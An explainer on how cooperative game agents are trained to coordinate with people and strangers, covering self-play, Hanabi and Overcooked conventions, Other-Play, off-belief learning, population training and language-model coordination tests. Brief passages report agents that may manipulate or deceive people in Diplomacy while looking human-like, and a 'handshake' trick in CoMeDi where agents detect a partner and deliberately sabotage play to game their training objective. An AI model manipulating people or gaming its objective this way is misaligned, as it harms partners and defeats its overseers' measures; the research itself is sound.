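# Human-model regularization and zero-shot coordination in agents that play alongside people

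## Why do agents that train with copies of themselves play badly with people?

Human-model regularization is a method for building agents that play alongside people, in which an agent learns or plans to score well but is penalized for acting unlike a learned model of human play. Zero-shot coordination is the related goal of cooperating well with independently trained partners, or with people, at the first meeting. Researchers study both mostly in games, where scores are exact and a computer can run millions of rounds. Both lines of work grew out of the finding that agents that learn cooperative games by playing copies of themselves tend to be poor partners for anyone except those copies, even though the same kind of training produced superhuman play in chess, Go and poker.

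### Self-play and its guarantee

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a situation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward, such as points scored. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. In a game with several players, the agent needs others to play with during training. People are too slow for this, since these methods typically need orders of magnitude more practice than a person does. Self-play uses copies of the agent as the other players.

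Whether self-play yields a good player depends on the kind of game, and explaining why requires two definitions. A best response is a policy that scores highest against a fixed partner or set of players. Let V_i(π_i, π_−i) be player i's expected score when i follows policy π_i and everyone else follows π_−i. Then π_i* is a best response to π_−i if V_i(π_i*, π_−i) ≥ V_i(π_i′, π_−i) for every policy π_i′. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to all the others, so nobody gains by changing alone. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) point out in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* that if self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium.

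In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, it doesn't matter which equilibrium an agent learns. Suppose the first player wants a payoff u to be high, the second wants it low, and both (a, b) and (a′, b′) are equilibria. Because b is a best response to a, u(a, b) ≤ u(a, b′). Because a′ is a best response to b′, u(a, b′) ≤ u(a′, b′). The same argument with the two equilibria swapped gives u(a′, b′) ≤ u(a′, b) ≤ u(a, b), so all four payoffs are equal. An agent can therefore learn one equilibrium without human data and get the same payoff against an opponent who learned another. An opponent who doesn't play an equilibrium strategy cannot lower the agent's payoff, since b was already the most damaging reply to a. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) write in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that in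 a balanced game, a player using an equilibrium strategy will not lose in expectation, whatever the opponent does.

### How cooperation breaks the guarantee

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) illustrate the difference with two tiny game trees. In each, the agent and then a human each move left or right.

In the competitive tree, the agent wants a high number and the human wants a low one. The agent plans for the worst case and goes right, where a human who plays well would go left and limit it to 3. The human goes right by mistake, and the agent gets 7. In the other tree, the two players share the reward. The agent goes left because both players would get 8, the best outcome on the tree, if the human then went right. The human goes left instead, and both get 1, the worst outcome. The competitive plan guaranteed the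 agent at least 3 whatever the human did, but the cooperative plan had no such guarantee because it relied on the human to move as a copy of the agent would.

The human in that second tree makes a mistake, but coordination can fail without one. When two drivers each choose a side of the road, both keeping left is an equilibrium and so is both keeping right. A driver used to keeping left will still crash into one used to keeping right, even though each is following a convention that works at home. Lerer and Peysakhovich call two equilibria incompatible when combining one player from each does not produce an equilibrium. They tested this in a grid-world traffic game with ten agents, where separate training runs settled on different sides of the road. Agents earned high rewards with partners from their own run and lower rewards with partners from a run that had settled on the other side.

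Which side of the road to drive on is a convention, an arbitrary shared habit that works only if all players follow it. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) summarizes his definition of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem among alternatives. *ConventionPlay* (2026) gives languages as an example. Two French speakers can cooperate, as can two English speakers, and knowing which language each person speaks is enough to predict whether a pair can cooperate.

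Bakhtin and colleagues argue that self-play alone doesn't guarantee good play with people in cooperative games, even with infinite compute and memory, because a complex game may allow arbitrarily many conventions and people use only a few of them. For example, an agent that learned from scratch through self-play in a game with free conversation would almost certainly not develop English.

### Overcooked

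Much of the evidence comes from three games. One is Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen, which Carroll and colleagues simplified for research. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery gives both players a reward of 20. A player has six actions: moving in any of four directions, doing nothing, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the player is facing. Both players can see the whole kitchen and the recipe never changes, so the difficulty comes from the floor plan. One layout is so cramped that the cooks bump into each other, another is a ring that they can travel in either direction, and a third divides the kitchen so that neither cook can finish a soup alone.

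In observations they label speculative, Carroll and colleagues describe what went wrong when people played with agents trained by self-play. In one layout with two pots, the agents had learned to use only the top one. People used both, so an agent would wait for soup from the top pot while its human partner filled the bottom one. In the ring layout, the agents usually relied on one direction of travel for each part of the task. When a person came the other way, the agent kept colliding with them until they stepped aside. Some people learned an agent's fixed route and kept out of its way, which may be why self-play agents fell less far behind with real people than with a simulated human in the same experiments.

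### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who can see every hand but their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colors. Each color has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per color, from 1 up to 5, for a maximum score of 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint by naming a color or a number and pointing out every matching card in another player's hand. Each hint uses one of eight information tokens, and discarding a card or completing a stack recovers one. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that fits no stack, and under the published rules it scores zero if it loses all three.

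In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints, too few to identify both the color and the number of the 25 cards it needs. Players therefore read meaning into the choice of hint. If a partner points out a lone red card when no red card is on the table, a sensible guess is that it is a red 1, since there would be little reason to mention it otherwise. Bard and colleagues note that beginners reason like this in their first game. Experienced players also use a move called the finesse. For example, Ann tells Cara that one of Cara's cards is a 2. Cara will assume she can play it, but it is a red 2 and the red 1 is not yet on the table. Ben, who sits between them, sees the red 2 and concludes that Ann would give this hint only if he held the red 1. He plays his newest card, and Cara can then play hers, so one hint produces two plays.

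Agents in self-play also learn to give hints extra meanings of their own. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that averaged 24.174 points with its own copy. When one player hinted "red" or "yellow", the other's next action was to play its newest card more than 80% of the time, whatever color that card was. A person who didn't know this convention would learn only which cards were red or yellow. The code is efficient because the newest card is usually the one a player knows least about, and Foerster and colleagues found two colors used this way in all of the strongest agents they examined. They estimate that roughly 40% of the information their agent conveyed came from conventions, and the rest from the literal content of hints and card counting.

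The codes differ from one training run to the next, so these agents fail with each other too. Bard and colleagues took ten agents from separate runs of one algorithm, added one agent from another algorithm, and had every pair play 1,000 two-player games. The agents scored 20 or more with their own copies. With the others, scores dropped sharply, and some agents scored essentially zero with every partner but themselves. One agent used color hints to mark the partner's fourth card as safe to discard, while another used different colors to indicate which card to play. A game in which the players lose all three lives scores zero, so these scores are lower than a count of cards played would be, but by either measure the partners were misreading each other.

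Human conventions can be measured as well. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) computed, for every card played in 425 games between people, the exact probability that the play would fail given only the literal hints and the visible cards. The plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than these probabilities imply. The gap was 16.4 points when people played with one of three rule-based AI partners, ranging from 24.1 with an agent that reasons about intent to 6.2 with one that doesn't. Neither sample is typical, because the human pairs came from a website whose community publishes and teaches a system of conventions, and two participants supplied more than half of the human plays in the games with AI.

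Fukushima and Puphal compared the human games with agents whose training admits conventions in stages, from level 1, which has none, to level 5. The level-5 agents scored 24.16, above the human average of 18.52. But agents at every level were far from matching people in one situation, where a hint touches one card and the player correctly responds by playing a different one. For color hints of this kind, the human gap was 61.3 points and the level-5 gap was 13.7. These plays make up under 3% of the human total. Still, the mismatch is hard to blame on weak play by the agents, since the level-5 agents lacked this human habit despite scoring higher than people.

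### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players on a map of Europe before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centers, and a player wins by controlling 18. Each player starts with three or four centers and the same number of units. Each turn, all players write orders for their units and reveal them together. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighboring province, carry another unit across water, or support another unit's move or defense, including a rival's. Attacks generally need support to succeed, so players depend on one another even though only one can win outright. In the full game, players negotiate before they write orders. The "no-press" version forbids messages, so players can signal only through their orders. A player often has more than 10^20 legal actions on a single turn.

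This game permits an unusually clean test, because it also has a two-player version, France against Austria, which is zero-sum. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human data, on both versions. In the two-player game DORA averaged 78% over 26 games against top human players, who had been free to practice against it first. (Even here the guarantee was only approximate. A bot trained solely to beat a frozen copy of DORA won 90.5% of its games.)

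The results were different in the seven-player game, where equal players would each average 14.3%. One DORA scored 11.0% among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human games, while one SearchBot scored only 1.1% among six DORAs. Weakness alone therefore doesn't explain DORA's low score, since SearchBot did even worse among DORAs. DORAs from two separate training runs also scored below average with each other, each getting between 3% and 8% among six copies of the other. This is partly because a support order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports. A player who supports an attack on one province while its ally attacks another wastes the order.

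The starting point of training made a large difference. When the same researchers began with networks trained on human games, their agent scored 36.3% among six SearchBots, though only 3.2% among six DORAs. These opponents were all programs. The evidence about play with people comes from a tournament that Bakhtin and colleagues ran the following year, after which three Diplomacy experts reviewed anonymized games by DORA. None rated its cooperation highly, and one said it had "a habit of annoying many players and doing badly as a result".

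### Imitating people and measuring the distance from them

If conventions are arbitrary, the obvious place to learn the human ones is from records of human play. Behavioral cloning uses supervised learning on these records to predict which action a person would take in each situation. It trains a policy to assign the highest possible probability to the actions people chose. The resulting policy can play the game itself, serve as a training partner for another agent, or act as a human proxy, a learned model of human play that stands in for people in testing. Its own play is limited because it copies people's mistakes along with their habits.

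A best response to the clone should do better, because it exploits the clone's strengths and covers for its weaknesses. But Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* that reinforcement learning can overfit to the clone's flaws. The agent may find strange moves that the clone happens to respond to well but that would confuse a human partner.

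One way to discourage strange moves is to charge for them, and that requires a measure of strangeness. The usual choice is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For an agent's policy π and a human-imitating policy τ in a given situation, it is

D_KL(π‖τ) = Σ_a π(a) ln(π(a)/τ(a)),

where the sum runs over the available actions a. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose that in some Hanabi position people give a hint 90% of the time and play an unknown card 10% of the time, while the agent does each half the time. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or −0.294 + 0.805, which comes to about 0.51 nats. An agent that always gave the hint would be only 0.11 nats from the human policy, and one that always gambled on the unknown card would be 2.30 nats away. If people never took some action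 at all, any use of it would make the divergence infinite.

The order of the two distributions matters. Measured from the human policy to the half-and-half agent, the divergence is 0.37 nats. Putting the agent's policy first, as above, penalizes the agent heavily for doing what people rarely do and lightly for dropping some of the things people commonly do.

### Two families of remedy

Hu and colleagues sort the attempts to fix self-play into two families by whether they use human data. Researchers who don't use it can prevent the agent from breaking the game's symmetries arbitrarily, so that it cannot decide that "red" is special, or train it with a varied population of partners so that no single private code succeeds. Those who do can train a best response to a policy cloned from the data, or penalize the agent for its KL divergence from such a policy, as the piKL family of algorithms does.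 In an early mixed approach, Lerer and Peysakhovich added a small sample of observed behavior to the self-play objective to steer training toward the convention already in use.

Human-anchored agents, which train or plan under such a penalty, may still manipulate people. Manipulation means steering a person's beliefs or choices by means the person would object to if they saw them. One such means is deception, which is systematically causing false beliefs for some end other than the truth. (A finesse in Hanabi relies on a partner's false belief, but it isn't manipulation because partners don't object to it.) A penalty for unusual behavior might limit manipulation by discouraging tactics that no person would use. But people bluff and betray one another in Diplomacy, so a model of how they play will include bluffs and betrayals, and an agent that stays close to the model can use them with little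 penalty. Its manipulation may also be harder to catch, because its moves look like the ones people are used to seeing.

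## Can an agent learn to play with strangers without any human data?

To train an agent without records of human play, designers need some principle for choosing, from all the ways to play a game, those a stranger could arrive at independently. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a setting in which several designers each train an agent, and the agents must then play together without any practice. The designers may agree beforehand on a general training method, but not on a policy or anything specific to the game. The aim is to find a method that produces compatible agents even when designers train them separately.

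Researchers test for this with cross-play, pairing agents from separate training runs. Suppose run A produces policies A₁ and A₂ for the two seats, and run B produces B₁ and B₂. If V is a pair's expected score, the self-play score of run A is V(A₁, A₂), and the cross-play score of the two runs is ½[V(A₁, B₂) + V(B₁, A₂)]. Bard and colleagues ran this kind of test in Hanabi. A large drop from self-play to cross-play is a sign of private conventions. A small drop is less informative, because agents that play badly with everyone have no drop either.

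### The lever game

The Other-Play paper illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. Nine of the levers pay 1.0 and the tenth pays 0.9, but only if both players pull the same one.

Two copies that train together can settle on any of the nine levers that pay 1.0 and score every time, so self-play doesn't favor the lever that pays 0.9. Strangers cannot tell the nine apart. If each picks one of them at random, they match with probability 9 × (1/9)² = 1/9, for an expected score of about 0.11. If both pull the 0.9 lever, they score roughly eight times as much. If each pulls the 0.9 lever with probability q and otherwise picks one of the nine at random, the expected score is 0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9, which is highest at q = 1. That lever would still be the best choice if it paid only 0.12.

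### Other-Play: shuffling the labels

Other-Play changes self-play so that agents learn to choose the odd lever, which is worth 0.9. It relies on symmetries, which are relabelings of a game's actions and observations that leave its rules and scores unchanged. Swapping two levers worth 1.0 is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever changes the scores.

The designer first lists the game's symmetries. Before each training game, the program draws one at random for each player and uses it to relabel the game for that player. The agent then plays with its copy and learns from the score. Training maximizes the average of V(φ₁(π₁), φ₂(π₂)) over random symmetries φ₁ and φ₂, where φ(π) is the policy π with its labels shuffled. An agent that always pulls "lever 3" scores 1/9 on average, because its copy's lever 3 is usually a different lever. The odd lever keeps its label under every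 relabeling, so pulling it scores 0.9.

In Hanabi the five colors are interchangeable, which gives 5! = 120 relabelings. Agents cannot learn a code such as "red means play your newest card" in Other-Play training, because the partner may see the red hint as a blue one. Numbers are not interchangeable, because a 1 must be played before a 2, so agents can still learn a private code based on number hints. In a preliminary test with people, Other-Play agents averaged higher scores than self-play agents did.

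Other-Play requires the designer to know the symmetries in advance, and it can't rule out some incompatible conventions that don't depend on labels. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give an example in which two players choose between two levers, see each other's choice, and choose again. If their first choices match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching, and either rule is optimal under Other-Play. But after a first-round match, a player who learned to repeat will always fail to match one who learned to switch.

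### Off-belief learning: ignoring hidden meanings

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) addresses private codes more directly by changing what an agent may infer from a partner's past actions. Training starts from a fixed base policy, which at level 1 acts at random. In each situation the agent evaluates, a belief model estimates the hidden facts as if the base policy had taken all the past actions. The agent then learns the best action on that assumption, with both players following the new policy from there on. Since a random player's choices carry no message, a hint at level 1 conveys only what the rules guarantee.

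The game Cat & Dog shows the effect. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which it is. In the version in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), both players gain 10 points for a correct guess and lose 10 for a wrong one. Alice can turn on a light with no penalty, remove the wall that hides the animal for a 5-point penalty, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can decline to guess for 0.5 points. Pairs that train together can agree that the light means "cat" and score 10. Other pairs will agree that it means "dog", and when a player who learned "cat" is matched with one who learned "dog", they both lose 10.

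Off-belief learning avoids this because Bob interprets Alice's move as if she had chosen it at random. If a random Alice turned on the light, the animal is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, so a guess is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0 and Bob does better to take the 0.5. For Alice, turning on the light is therefore worth 0.5, ending the game is worth 1, and removing the wall is worth 10 − 5 = 5. She removes the wall, and so does every other Alice trained this way.

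Designers can then repeat the procedure, using the level-1 policy as the base for level 2, and so on. Each level may read more into a partner's actions than the one below. Researchers can track this with the convention gap from the last section, which measures how much more often plays succeed than literal hints imply. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima and colleagues found a gap of 1.57 percentage points at level 1 and 21.68 at level 5. When they paired level-1 agents from separate runs, the gap was 1.22 points, so the agents used hardly any private code that a new partner wouldn't share.

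Fukushima and Puphal's October 2026 comparison with people also shows how far the method gets without human data. About three quarters of the level-5 gap comes from the habit of playing a card immediately after the partner points it out by color. If the hints are read literally, these plays should fail 41.1% of the time, but they fail 0.8% of the time. People have the same habit, and their gap for such plays is almost identical (40.9 points, compared with 40.3 for the agents), so the agents arrived at a real human convention on their own. However, they did not arrive at the finesse, and they seldom try such plays. In its clearest form, people played a card that no hint had touched right after a color hint to a different card. Based on the hints' literal meaning, these plays had a 69.6% chance of failing, but people failed 5.7% of the time. Adding levels doesn't account for the difference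 between people and the agents, and Fukushima and Puphal suggest that beliefs built up from a fixed base policy may be unable to express this kind of hint.

*Off-Belief Learning* tested its agents with a human proxy trained on games from the website Board Game Arena, which gives weaker evidence than testing them with people.

### A good score and a poor rating

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had people play with a learned Other-Play agent and with SmartBot, a hand-coded agent. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every subjective measure, including trust and teamwork, and generally viewed the learned agent negatively. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) still uses an Other-Play agent as an example of an agent that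 scores well with other programs but gets poor ratings from people.

SmartBot's rules include common human conventions, so the comparison isn't between agents with and without human knowledge. Other-Play removes the arbitrary color codes but doesn't replace them with human conventions. Hand-written rules also had limits. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), the best average score a rule-based agent had reached with people by then was 15, compared with 17 for pairs of people on a Hanabi website.

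### Training against many partners

Other-Play and off-belief learning try to leave the agent with no arbitrary habits. Population methods let the partners have such habits and train one agent to cope with all of them. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, call their version Fictitious Co-Play. It has two stages:

- The designers train many pairs of agents by self-play, starting each run from a different random seed, and save copies along the way. Different runs supply different conventions, and the unfinished copies stand in for less skilled players.
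- They then train a single agent as a best response to the whole pool, drawing a partner at random each time. The agent sees the history of the current game, so it can learn to work out what sort of partner it has.

The resulting agent scored significantly higher when playing Overcooked with people than agents from self-play and ordinary population training did. It also outscored an agent trained with a behavioral clone of human players, an approach covered in the next section. People strongly preferred it to all of these agents.

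Every partner in that pool, whatever its skill, was trained to earn as many points as possible. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao et al., 2023) shows how this can fail with people. In one of its Overcooked kitchens, players can make onion soup or tomato soup, but fetching tomatoes takes much more walking. All the partners in the Fictitious Co-Play pool learned to make only onion soup, so the final agent did too. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent added onions to the same pot, and the mixed soup matched no order and earned nothing.

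Their remedy, hidden-utility self-play, gives some training partners their own preferences. One player in each pair maximizes the game's score, while the other maximizes a hidden reward that puts random weights on events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. The researchers keep the partners that behave most differently from one another, add ordinary partners, and train the final agent on the mixture. They prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward makes it an equilibrium. This is a weak guarantee, since a reward that is always zero makes every policy equally good. In practice, the method depends on the designer listing the events that people might care about.

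Yu and colleagues first tested the agents with a scripted player that only puts tomatoes into the pot. The Fictitious Co-Play agent averaged 15.6 points with it and the hidden-utility agent 277.9. They then recruited 60 people and split them into five groups, one for each kitchen. In the tomato kitchen, the Fictitious Co-Play agent put a wrong ingredient into a partly filled pot 0.37 times per game on average and never correctly added a tomato. The hidden-utility agent made 0.21 such mistakes and 1.41 correct additions. With people who preferred onions, the hidden-utility agent scored almost as well as the Fictitious Co-Play agent, 340 to 344. In a kitchen with three pots, the hidden-utility agent scored 383 with people and the Fictitious Co-Play agent 317. In two of the three simpler kitchens, all the methods did about equally well.

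Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, look for variety in a different place. Two runs of self-play may differ only in the path a cook takes around a counter, which no partner would notice. Their algorithm, CoMeDi, therefore adds a convention to the pool only if it works badly with those already there. Each new policy π trains to maximize

V(π, π) − α V(π, π*) + β V_mixed(π, π*),

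where π* is the most compatible earlier convention, and α and β are weights. The first term asks for a good score with a copy and the second for a bad score with π*.

The third term prevents a kind of cheating called a handshake. An agent can put a plate in an odd place at the start of a game and check whether its partner picks it up. If the partner doesn't, the agent can infer that it is playing with π* and sabotage the game. It is then rewarded for a new convention even though it cooks exactly as before. To stop this, CoMeDi also starts games from positions reached by a random mixture of the two kinds of play and rewards the agent for cooperating from there. A missed handshake then no longer reveals which partner the agent has. In a small balancing game, agents trained without this term deliberately stepped off the beam in 16% of games with the earlier convention, while agents trained with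 it did not.

Twenty-five people then played Overcooked in the ring-shaped kitchen with four agents. CoMeDi averaged 3.68, an otherwise identical agent without the third term 2.48, an agent trained on a pool chosen for statistical variety 2.24, and a self-play agent 2.08. An expert human partner averaged 3.25. Although 20 of the 25 people mostly followed the same convention as the self-play agent, none followed one convention throughout, and the agent seems to have scored poorly because it handled departures from its convention badly.

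### Methods from 2026

Recent work mostly still trains agents with varied partners, but looks for ways to create that variety with less computation or to adapt faster. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) creates varied partners by penalizing them for entering chosen states of the game. In a cooking game, for example, a partner that loses points for standing near one spot finds another route to the same soup. The main agent trains half the time with these partners and half the time with copies of itself, and is never told which states are penalized. States the task requires, such as the place where a cook picks up a dish, are chosen for the penalty less often as training goes on.

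In the ring kitchen, plain self-play agents scored 287 with their own copies and 41 in cross-play. Fictitious Co-Play agents scored 159 and 166, and state-blocking agents scored 333 and 316. Forty people played 60-second games with agents from each method. State blocking had the highest average score in all five kitchens, the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for smooth cooperation. In this study, as in that of Yu and colleagues, the researchers who invented a method also trained the agents it was compared with, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than the finding that variety helps.

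*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets each player see only the nearby squares, as a cook in a real kitchen can't see into every corner. Its agent keeps a running estimate of where a hidden partner is and what it will do next. During training, these estimates are checked against the partner's true position and actions, which the agent never sees in play. Sixty-six people each played with this agent and two others. They scored highest with this agent and ranked it first most often. When the partners were programs, the estimates helped most with those that spent the most time out of sight.

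A single agent trained on a large pool of partners may learn one average way of playing. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) instead group the partners by how well they play with one another and train a specialist for each group. Other networks predict the partner's next goal, such as fetching an onion, and the agent switches to the specialist whose group best fits the prediction. In Overcooked, with only programs as partners, this matched or beat a single best response in six of seven kitchens when players could see everything, and in all seven when they couldn't.

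Joint attention addresses a case that shuffling labels cannot solve. If two players must pick the same card from five that differ only in color and position, no card stands out. Other-Play removes private codes and leaves the players guessing, so they match one time in five. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) let each agent see which objects its partner's network was attending to, and trained it to attend to what the partner would look at next. Agents from separate training runs then picked the same card 82% of the time. The researchers tested only programs, and a person has no attention map to transmit, although a camera that tracks the person's gaze might supply something similar.

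### Language-model agents and strangers

In November 2026, Hayler and colleagues reported that large language models can fail to coordinate with unfamiliar partners, even though they already know a great deal about people. They gave models written descriptions of nine small games and told them that their partners had been developed independently. In Cat & Dog, pairs of different models averaged well below the 5 points that removing the wall guarantees. In one Cat & Dog game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that either meaning for the light was arbitrary, then used "on" for cat as the usual choice. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "on" for dog the natural convention and guessed accordingly.

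Models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of trials to about 5%. It behaved as if it and its copy would agree on the natural signal, but its choices were not consistent enough for that. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast failed often in seven of the nine games.

Most of these experiments used models from around the end of 2025. A smaller check on newer models gave mixed results. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, while GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2 had. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, had made the safe choice from the start, so general ability is a poor guide to this skill.

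Knowing what words mean can help or hurt coordination. In a game that depends on how the meanings of a player's observations relate to those of its possible actions, models that picked each move as they played did as well as people, while models that wrote a program to play for them did poorly. In a variant of the lever game, one lever paid 1.01, slightly more than the rest, and another carried a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, and Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. Each choice is sensible, but together they score nothing. When models wrote programs to play Cat & Dog, many assigned meanings alphabetically, which fails if one designer works in English and the other in German, where *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

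Hayler and colleagues improved coordination by giving every model the same short list of principles, such as avoiding any signal that an equivalent signal could replace. The models then always removed the wall. Giving language models shared principles is like having designers agree on a training method. But in games that gave partners time to build a convention as they played, the principles led the models to keep to the safe option and never build one.

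### What people have to supply

All these methods lack information about which arbitrary choices people have already made. The nine equal levers are interchangeable to a program, but if they stood in a row, many people might pull the first. Programs that practice only with each other cannot learn which lever people favor.

A natural language is the largest such set of choices. If two players may exchange any message at any time, the rules don't tie any word to a meaning. Other-Play shuffles unfamiliar words as it does the nine levers, which erases any meanings the agents give them. Off-belief learning does not help here, because in Hanabi it relies on the rules making every hint true. A free message from a random speaker carries no information, so a level-1 listener ignores it, and a level-1 speaker has no reason to link a fact to one message rather than another.

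Population methods do allow codes, but the agent must then work out its partner's code during play. In a toy game that Ni and colleagues built, Alice signals one of four numbers with one of four actions, and Bob sees the right answer after each round. There are only 4! = 24 one-to-one codes, so Bob can work out Alice's in a few rounds. A vocabulary of a thousand words would allow 1,000! one-to-one codes, a number with more than 2,500 digits, and a stranger in conversation doesn't reveal the true meaning of each sentence after saying it. An agent that negotiates with people in their own language therefore has to learn that language from what people have written or said.

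## What does an agent gain by training with a model of human play?

Records of human play show which conventions people use, but researchers typically have only a few dozen games, and reinforcement learning needs millions of time steps. Researchers usually train a behavioral clone on the records and let the agent practice with the clone for as long as it needs. The experiment by Carroll and colleagues is the benchmark for later Overcooked studies.

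### One clone for training and another for testing

Carroll and colleagues recruited people online to play Overcooked in pairs. They discarded games that were cut short or that scored below roughly what one person could score alone, which left 12 to 17 games for each of five kitchens. They split each kitchen's games at random into two halves and trained a clone on each half. The agent practiced with one clone and was tested with the other, which stood in for a human.

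The clones were small networks that looked only at the current state of the game. They sometimes repeated the same useless action, so the researchers added a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in one spot. In three kitchens, most clones paired with copies of themselves scored about as well as an average person did. They scored much lower in the divided kitchen and in Counter Circuit, a ring-shaped kitchen where the best plan is to pass onions across a central counter instead of carrying them around it.

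Once the clone h is fixed, the agent can treat its partner as part of the environment. If the agent takes action a in state s, the probability of reaching state s′ is

T_h(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b h(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b),

where b runs over the partner's actions and T describes the rules of the game. This is an ordinary single-player problem, so a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can search for a best response to the clone. Carroll and colleagues used one called proximal policy optimization (PPO). In all but one kitchen they started with self-play and gradually switched to the clone, because agents that practiced with a competent clone from the start tended to let it do all the work.

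They compared this agent with one trained through self-play, with the clone itself, and with planners, which search for a good sequence of actions instead of learning a policy. They also tried population-based training, in which three agents practiced with one another and a modified copy of the best agent regularly replaced the worst.

### Results with the proxy and with people

When paired with the proxy, the self-play and population-trained agents struggled to match the clone itself. The agent trained with the clone scored much higher than either, but lower than a reference agent trained with the proxy. That gap measures how much the inaccuracy of the human model reduced the agent's score.

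Sixty people then played all five kitchens, and each person played with only one kind of agent. The type of agent had a significant effect on the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). The clone-trained agent scored higher than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01). These results exclude 41 games, many of which the researchers removed because the person seemed to be testing the agent's limits instead of cooking. When the uncooperative games were included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = .06), while the advantage over population-based training remained significant.

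The gain also varied by kitchen. The clone-trained agent did best in three and about as well as the better of its two rivals in the other two. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the clone's quality explains much of this variation, since the clone predicted people very poorly in the divided kitchen and in Counter Circuit. In some kitchens, teams of a person and the clone-trained agent outscored pairs of people. An agent that only imitated people would be unlikely to do that, although the researchers did not test the clone with people.

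In the ring kitchen, where self-play agents got in people's way, the clone-trained agent seemed more flexible, sometimes leading and sometimes following. It kept to the shorter path when carrying a plate to collect soup, even if a person was in the way, but usually went whichever way the person had chosen when carrying onions.

### When the human model is wrong

An agent can overfit to a clone's flaws because the clone's predictions are reasonable only in situations that the recordings cover well. Elsewhere they are guesses, some too favorable to the agent and some not favorable enough. An optimizer that compares thousands of plans will tend to select those for which the guesses err in its favor. The more thoroughly it searches, the more of these errors it finds, and a real partner won't behave as the clone wrongly predicted.

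Carroll and colleagues' experiment shows how badly a planner can do with a wrong model of its partner. A planner did well with the proxy when it had that exact proxy as its model. When it had the other clone as its model instead, it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. Both clones came from the same group of players, so the model wasn't wildly wrong. But the researchers had made all the players deterministic to keep the computation manageable. If the planner predicts that its partner will step aside and the partner stays put, the next state is the same as the last one, and both players repeat their moves indefinitely. A little randomness would have broken many of these loops, so a learned agent would usually fail less severely.

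Errors of this kind can also distort tests. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) warn that an agent trained with one clone can exploit a proxy built the same way, so its score may not reflect how well it would play with people. In Counter Circuit, a clone-trained agent and an agent trained by their method scored similarly with a proxy, but with real people the clone-trained agent scored 53.5 and the other 91.1.

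Carroll and colleagues suggest collecting new games between people and the current agent and retraining the clone on them, which would correct its predictions where the agent relies on them. Each round would take more human time, and the clone still couldn't adapt to its partner within a game, as people do.

### Using the records only to choose a convention

Lerer and Peysakhovich use human data in a way that avoids a separate clone. Their method, observationally augmented self-play, trains the policies of all the players together, as in self-play, but adds a reward for matching a small set D of observed decisions. Player i maximizes

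V_i(π_i, π_−i) + w Σ_{(s,a) ∈ D_i} ln π_i(a | s),

where D_i holds the observed decisions of player i and w sets how much they count. The second term is the behavioral cloning objective. The observations don't have to teach the agent to play well, since self-play does that. They only have to steer training toward the convention that the group already follows.

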